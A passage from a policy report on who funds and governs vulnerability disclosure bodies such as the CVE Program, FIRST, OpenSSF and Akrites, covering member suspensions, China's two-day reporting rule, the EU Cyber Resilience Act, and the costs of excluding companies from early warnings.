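But a good record is limited reassurance when renewal depends on one office. If the chance of a lapse were 5% at each yearly renewal, the chance of at least one lapse in ten years would be about 40%. The 5% is only an illustration, but the 2025 scare makes it hard to argue that the true figure is close to zero.

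A related program, MS-ISAC, did lose its federal funding in September 2025. It shares threat warnings with state and local governments and helps them respond to attacks, and is run by the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US nonprofit. According to CIS's *2025 Year in Review*, CIS covered more than $1 million a month in costs for over 19,000 organizations until it could offer them paid membership. Twelve states then bought membership for every eligible public body in the state.

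MS-ISAC survived because CIS had its own money and members could see what they would lose. Local governments can join a paid service, but a similar change would be harder for the CVE Program, because charging people to read CVE records would defeat the purpose of shared identifiers. A better safeguard would be a reserve large enough to run the basic service for a year, funded by several governments and companies, and a contract requiring many months' notice before it ends. The IETF already has something close to this, since the Internet Society renewed its support in January 2024, three years before the previous agreement ran out.

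### Can bodies restrain their donors?

OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega have several donors, but most of them build or sell AI. If maintainers wanted Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to report vulnerabilities more slowly, they might ask OpenSSF to write the norm. OpenSSF would then be telling its donors to do less of something that makes their models look good.

Donors also take part directly in decisions. In 2024 three of the four people who led Alpha-Omega worked for Microsoft, Google and AWS, its only funders. They made every major decision unanimously. In 2025, 18 of the 20 members of OpenSSF's Governing Board worked for companies, including Microsoft, Google, AWS and Apple. These people know the software well, and nothing suggests that they have blocked a rule to protect their employers, though outsiders would find it hard to notice if a rule was never proposed.

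So far, developers who depend on AI companies for funding have still made decisions that inconvenience those companies. The Linux Foundation, whose members include AI companies, employs Kroah-Hartman and Linus Torvalds. The kernel still adopted a rule that makes AI-found bugs public, which denies finders the long embargoes they might prefer. However, kernel developers have unusual power because every large technology company needs their software. A project that depends on one grant has more reason to avoid upsetting its funder.

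Defenders of the donations can reply that companies that create the extra work ought to pay for it. Refusing their money would leave volunteers with the same reports and no help. On the estimate above, Anthropic's $4 million would pay for about three months of checking and fixing its own reports. Its full contribution is larger, because it also contributed to the March grant and pays outside firms to check findings. Even so, the argument supports asking for more money with fewer conditions.

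A weakness in the argument is that AI companies didn't write the flaws. They found mistakes that attackers might have found later, and everyone who runs the software benefits from the repair. One estimate in Zorz's article is that firms would spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source didn't exist. Users therefore owe part of the cost too, but most never pay. A fee for each report would also shift the cost to honest finders and could lead them to report less.

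It would be fairer for AI companies to pay for the sudden increase in checking and for large users to pay for steady maintenance. Both could commit the money for several years, with a limit on any one company's share and with maintainers holding a majority of the votes on how to spend it. A company would then gain little by threatening to leave, and a governance body would risk less by making decisions the company dislikes.

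Anthropic's 30-day deadline for serious flaws, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, may soon test OpenSSF's independence. If small projects say they can't keep up, OpenSSF will have to decide whether to publicly ask Anthropic, one of its donors, to give them more time.

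## Who takes part, who is left out, and whose rules prevail

If OpenSSF asks Anthropic for more time, Anthropic can say no. A body that can't give orders depends on legitimacy, meaning that people follow its decisions because they think it has the right to make them. They may think so because anyone could take part, the procedure was fair, experts made the decision, or earlier advice worked. Legitimacy is hardest to earn from organizations that had no say, such as a hospital in Kenya or a router maker in Shenzhen.

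Openness conflicts with secrecy, so few bodies can pass every test. The IETF publishes nearly all its work and can let anyone take part. FIRST and Akrites handle information that attackers could use, so they have to choose whom to trust, and governments now make part of that choice.

### Who can join and who can vote

| Body | Who can take part | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| IETF | Anyone, as an individual | Working groups by rough consensus, then a steering group that a committee of volunteers selects |
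| FIRST | Teams with two sponsors; individuals can join without a vote | A ten-person board that member teams elect; bylaw changes need two thirds of the vote |
| OpenSSF | Anyone in technical work; companies pay for Board seats | The Governing Board on money, a nine-member council on technical work |
| Akrites | Organizations that contribute engineers or money | Its launch announcement doesn't explain |
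| CVE Program | Organizations that qualify as numbering authorities | A Board that chooses its own new members, with CISA as sponsor |
| CERT/CC | Anyone can report a flaw | Its staff, under federal contracts |
| ICANN | Anyone, through its policy groups | Its board, with advice from governments |

The IETF has the fairest procedure on paper. Each year ten volunteers, drawn at random from regular participants, choose who fills the open seats on its steering group, and no more than two of the ten may share an employer. Anyone can appeal a decision.

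Taking part requires time and money, though. The IETF meets for a week three times a year, usually on different continents. If each trip costs $3,000, a regular participant spends $9,000 and three working weeks a year. A large vendor can afford to send dozens of engineers, but the three volunteers behind the compression library probably can't afford to send one person. They could attend online or argue on the mailing lists, but people whose employers pay them to follow the discussion have an advantage there too.

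An open body also admits companies that others distrust. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a US congressional panel on the Chinese Communist Party, alleged that Futurewei, Huawei's American research company, joined the Internet Society in 2020 as Huawei's name disappeared from the membership list. Futurewei then took part in a society event on New IP, Huawei's plan to redesign the internet's basic protocol. The committee is a declared critic of Huawei, and its account gives no evidence that the event changed an IETF standard. Huawei had taken New IP to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency whose members are governments, and study groups there rejected it in 2020. A government that dislikes an IETF decision can still turn to the ITU, where it has a formal vote.

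#### FIRST

FIRST puts trust ahead of openness when it admits members. FIRST (2023) describes 15 steps to membership that take about seven months. An applicant team needs two sponsors, one of which visits it, in person or by video, and checks it on 11 points, such as whether its management has given it a clear mandate. The application then goes to a mailing list of all member teams. An objection that the team and its sponsors can't resolve ends the application, so a team from a distrusted country could fail for reasons unrelated to its competence.

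FIRST has kept growing despite the procedure, but its leadership is less global than its membership. After the June 2026 election, FIRST had three board members from US organizations, two from Switzerland and one each from France, Norway, Japan, Uruguay and the Dominican Republic. Nobody on the board came from Africa, China or India.

In June the members passed two of three proposed bylaw changes and blocked the third, which would have cut the board to nine people and lengthened their terms to three years. A board member then surveyed the membership and found that people wanted clearer reasons and more time before such votes. Only 55 people answered, in an organization of more than 800 teams, so the survey is weak evidence of what the rest think. Still, the board's loss on the third proposal is better evidence of fair procedure than an unbroken record of wins would be.

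#### OpenSSF and Akrites

Contributors to OpenSSF elect six of the nine members of its Technical Advisory Council, and the Governing Board appoints the other three. Most Board seats go to companies that pay for membership. Under OpenSSF's *Participation Agreement*, a premier member pays $250,000 a year and appoints one representative. Smaller companies pay between $5,000 and $50,000 and elect one representative for every ten of them, up to three. Individual contributors together elect one, and the chair of the Technical Advisory Council also has a seat.

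The charter limits any group of related companies to two Board votes, which keeps a single donor from taking over. Board meetings are private by default. A simple majority can amend the charter if the Linux Foundation agrees, so the companies could vote to remove the contributors' seat. The contributors couldn't stop them, though there is no evidence that the companies plan to do this.

Akrites is harder to judge. Of the 19 founding members the Linux Foundation named, all but Ericsson and Vodafone are American. Its announcement promises to return fixes "on maintainers' terms" but doesn't explain how members vote or who decides which packages are critical. The DropTimes' *Akrites Sets Coordinated Model for Open Source Vulnerability Response* describes commenters asking how Akrites would define critical projects and whether company money would put pressure on projects with different priorities.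 The clearest sign of acceptance would be maintainers taking Akrites' patches when they are free to refuse them.

The CVE Program and CERT/CC have little formal democracy and rely more on their usefulness and expertise. CISA's Chris Butera told FIRST's podcast that the CVE Program now has more than 500 numbering authorities. These organizations agreed to follow the program's rules because a common number for each vulnerability helps them, but their consent doesn't give them control over the program, which one government pays for.

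### Countries with no one to call

A country needs an incident response team before it can join most of this work. *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (Dominioni and Hinkel, 2025), a brief from the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that 96% of countries in Europe have a national team, compared with 87% in Asia, 71% in the Americas, 59% in Africa and 43% in Oceania. Roughly 22 African countries therefore have no official team to receive a warning and pass it to hospitals and power companies. AfricaCERT, a regional forum, can step in as a last resort.

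Dominioni and Hinkel consulted staff of 12 national teams, including those of Brazil, Japan, Russia and South Africa. They call lack of trust a systemic problem that gets worse across borders, and they give several causes. A government may not want its team to help countries whose foreign policy it opposes. Other teams may hesitate to work with one that belongs to a defense ministry. When staff who know their foreign counterparts leave, the relationship is lost. Some teams share information only in exchange for something, or answer a request for help only once the incident is spreading to their own networks.

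Personal trust also held together the early responders whom Slayton and Clarke studied, and it still has the same weakness. A friendship between two engineers can survive a diplomatic quarrel, but a newcomer from a poor country lacks such contacts. FIRST is trying to create them. It held regional meetings in Argentina, Mexico and South Korea in the second half of 2026, and with German support it is helping West African countries build trust between their teams.

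The usual answer to quarrels between governments is to keep response teams politically neutral. Under one of the UN's 11 voluntary norms, states should not attack one another's authorized response teams or use their own teams for attacks. Dominioni and Hinkel argue that a team's standing abroad depends heavily on how its government set it up. By that reasoning, Gold Eagle, whose members include the Pentagon and the NSA, will struggle to attract foreign reports even if it handles them well.

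### Suspended members

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed companies. FIRST, a US nonprofit, suspended Huawei that September on legal advice. CFR's *Cyber Week Review* (2019) explains that nobody was sure whether the information members share could count as a restricted export.

FIRST suspended Huawei, cutting off its access to the forum's special interest groups and automated platform for sharing malware information, according to FierceTelecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei*. FIRST said it regretted the decision, and Chris Gibson argued that everyone should work to limit the effect of sanctions on incident responders. The suspension was supposed to be temporary, but Trusted Introducer, a directory of response teams, still lists Huawei's product security team as having been outside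 FIRST since September 2, 2019. That entry was last changed in August 2026.

The IETF faced the same law and changed nothing. IETF Administration LLC's *Compliance with Recent U.S. Export Regulations* (2019) says the rules generally don't cover information that people publish or submit for open publication, which describes nearly everything the IETF does. FIRST's members share details in private because attackers could use them, and this privacy, though useful in an emergency, exposed FIRST to export law.

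Huawei found other partners in OIC-CERT, a network of response teams from Islamic countries. It joined with sponsors from the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia, according to Gulf News' *Chinese telecom giants's name was sponsored by UAE and Malaysia entities*, which calls the move a rebuff to American pressure. Joining may also have been practical, since operators in those countries use Huawei's equipment and need to know about flaws in it.

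FIRST didn't exclude China as a whole. Ransomware.live's *8 CSIRTs / CERTs in China*, a third-party list from March 2026, cites FIRST as its source for the national team CNCERT/CC and the teams of Alibaba, China Mobile, Dahua and Hikvision. The United States put Dahua and Hikvision on the Entity List in October 2019. If the two companies are still members, the law gave FIRST more freedom to keep listed companies than its treatment of Huawei implies.

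#### Russia and Belarus

In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian teams. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Kaspersky’s statement on the FIRST membership suspension* (2022) complained that the decision called "the fundamental principle of trust" into question and appealed to the impartiality of technical experts. CovertAction Magazine, a fierce critic of US foreign policy, says the other suspended Russian teams included the central bank's team and RU-CERT, a FIRST member since 2002. TF-CSIRT, the European network of response teams, also lists RU-CERT's accreditation as suspended, with an entry date of February 28, four days after the invasion began.

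ICANN made the opposite choice that month when it refused Ukraine's request to withdraw Russia's domains, including .ru, from the global system. It said that its job is to keep the internet working and that it doesn't punish countries.

Both decisions make sense given what the two bodies do. Removing .ru would have cut off millions of ordinary people, including Russians who opposed the war. FIRST's members share information in confidence, and Ukrainian teams under attack could hardly describe their defenses to colleagues whom the Russian state might compel to talk. But Russian teams also deal with ordinary crime, so the suspension leaves a bank outside Russia with fewer official contacts to ask when it wants a phishing server in Moscow shut down.

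### China's two-day rule

China's rules on flaws in network products took effect on September 1, 2021. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. If the flaw is in a component from another supplier, the company must tell that supplier at once. Nobody may give details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organizations or individuals other than the maker of the affected product.

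The exception lets a Chinese researcher who finds the flaw in the compression library write to the three volunteers who maintain it, but apparently not to CERT/CC, Akrites or Athena, because they don't make the library. The rules thus cut Chinese finders off from the coordinators whose job is to warn everyone else. They also make embargoes harder to keep, because a Chinese router maker that receives a private warning about the library must tell the ministry within two days, even if it promised the maintainers to keep the warning secret.

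Log4Shell tested these rules within three months. An Alibaba Cloud engineer told Apache about the flaw first, and the ministry learned of it more than two weeks later, on December 9. The ministry then suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing threat information, because the company had not reported promptly. The two-day duty covers a company's own products, so it isn't clear that the duty applied to a component from Apache. But the suspension showed other Chinese companies that the ministry expected to be told promptly about such flaws.

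Foreign officials fear that the ministry passes unrepaired flaws to Chinese spies. In 2023 Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, traced how reports of flaws pass from the ministry to bodies that work with the Ministry of State Security. Microsoft said in 2022 that Chinese state groups' growing use of zero-days probably reflected the new rules. The timing fits that explanation, though such groups were already becoming more capable. China has similar grounds for suspicion. The US government has a formal process for deciding which flaws to keep for its own use, and the WannaCry worm of 2017 spread using a stolen NSA exploit.

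The rules don't seem to have stopped Chinese companies from publishing flaws in their own products. Mosk found that they published more after April 2026 than before. His data start well after the rules took effect, so they can't show how much the companies would have published without the rules.

### Europe's rules and Europe's database

Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required companies that sell connected products in Europe to report any flaw in them that attackers are exploiting. The duty applies to American and Chinese companies as well, and violators can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

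| | China's rules | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Which flaws | Any flaw in the maker's product | Only flaws that attackers are already exploiting |
| Deadline | Two days | First warning in 24 hours, more detail in 72 hours, final report 14 days after a fix exists |
| Who receives the report | The industry ministry | A national response team and ENISA |
| Sharing abroad | Only with the product's maker | No ban |

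In Europe, a company can keep a flaw under embargo without telling any official if nobody has exploited it, while Chinese law requires the company to report it. Europe's rule therefore interferes much less with coordinated disclosure. But in 2023 dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that the European reporting duty would reveal details of unrepaired flaws to many government agencies and create a tempting target. The final text lets a national team delay passing a report to other countries in exceptional cases, which helps only if the teams use that power well.

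The duty covers companies that no voluntary body could reach. A firm that builds the compression library into a European accounting program never qualified for the distributors' private list, but it must now watch for attacks on its product and report them. The three volunteers have no such duty, so they still depend on those companies to tell them about attacks.

#### A second database

ENISA opened the European Vulnerability Database in May 2025, a month after the US contract for the CVE Program nearly lapsed. The database uses its own identifiers and links them to CVE identifiers where they exist. In the spring of 2026, ENISA announced at a conference that it would become a top-level root in the CVE Program. This eased the fear of a split that Gibson described to Infosecurity Magazine.

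As a top-level root, ENISA answers to no other root, so it now has more influence over how the program develops. But CISA and MITRE still control the program's funding and operations. The European database gives ENISA a fallback if American funding stops. Gibson thinks the industry would rebuild the CVE Program in some form after a collapse, but he recalled that the initiatives launched after the 2025 scare had begun to fragment the system.

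Europe had a working alternative when it got its senior role, which may have helped. Few other regions could do the same. China runs its own databases, but its companies also take part in the CVE Program, and Huawei assigns CVE identifiers to flaws in its own products. Huawei lost its place in FIRST but still takes part in the CVE Program, whose records are public.

### What exclusion protects and what it costs

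Anthropic restricted Mythos along the same national lines. The launch partners were all American. The later expansion reached organizations in more than 15 countries, but its terms bar any company under Chinese or Russian control, wherever the company operates. Mosk compares this to an export control written by a private company.

The argument for such limits is that an AI model that writes working exploits is dangerous in itself, and a company that must obey a hostile government can't promise to use it only for defense. The same reasoning applies to a list of unrepaired flaws. A Chinese member of an embargo might be honest and still have to report the flaw to its government within two days. Other members know this, and some would stop sharing the flaws they find.

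Critics of excluding companies from early disclosure argue that the same code is used across borders. Huawei and Lenovo ship products that contain the same open source libraries as their American competitors' products. If they learn of a flaw only on the day it is made public, their customers in Indonesia or Nigeria get the fix late. Attackers can hijack those customers' machines and use them against anyone, including those who were told about the flaw early. Excluded companies also have less reason to report the flaws they find to those who excluded them.

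The balance depends heavily on what a hostile government would do with early notice. Suppose the compression library is in a billion devices, of which 20 million are routers from an excluded manufacturer. Telling that manufacturer ten days before release lets it update the routers ten days sooner, which prevents 200 million device-days of exposure. If its government learns of the flaw two days after the warning and attacks every device, a billion devices face attack for the remaining eight days, a total of 8 billion device-days. On these numbers, the warning does more good than harm only if the chance of such an attack is below 2.5%.

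Spies rarely attack everyone, though. If the government used the flaw against 100,000 chosen devices, the harm would be 800,000 device-days, and warning the manufacturer would be the better choice by this measure even if misuse were certain. Device-days understate the harm from spying, because a day of access to a defense ministry does more damage than a day of access to a home router. By this reasoning, early warning is better for flaws that criminals would exploit on a mass scale, and secrecy is better for flaws mainly useful against a few important targets.

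A coordinator could also tell an excluded manufacturer about a flaw only 48 hours before release. The manufacturer's government would then have at most two days' notice, which is enough time to write an exploit, as PHP2Shell showed, but far less than a full embargo allows. The manufacturer could also have its update closer to ready when the flaw becomes public.

### Evidence of consent outside the United States and Europe

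The most useful evidence of whether people elsewhere accept these bodies would be whether teams cooperate when doing so is a burden. Membership figures aren't conclusive, since a team may stay in FIRST because it has no better option. In 2009 the great majority of country registries agreed to block Conficker's domain names at ICANN's request, though most had no contract that obliged them to. Nobody knows whether they would do the same today. ICANN could find out by running an exercise with all of them and publishing how many took part in each region.

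Researchers could also measure how often national teams answer one another. Under the maturity model that FIRST uses to assess applicants, a person should reply to another team within two working days. Teams in several countries could send every national team the same kind of routine report, such as a list of infected computers on its networks, and record which teams replied. If a Brazilian team answers teams in Japan, Kenya and the United States equally often, politics is probably not affecting its replies. If national teams reply to American teams much less often than to others, the American-based bodies have a problem that doesn't show in their membership totals.

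Researchers could check whether the common system is splitting by counting how many new entries in the Chinese and European databases have no CVE identifier, and how many finders credited in foreign projects work in China, India, Africa or Latin America. A rising share of entries without a CVE identifier would mean that some flaws no longer reach the shared catalog. A fall in credits for one country after a new law or a suspension would suggest that its researchers had stopped reporting abroad.

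Dominioni and Hinkel's interviews are a good start on asking people directly, but they covered only countries that already have a team. The 41% of African countries without one, and the teams that FIRST has suspended, are the most likely to see these bodies as belonging to others. A survey that left them out would overstate how much consent these bodies have.
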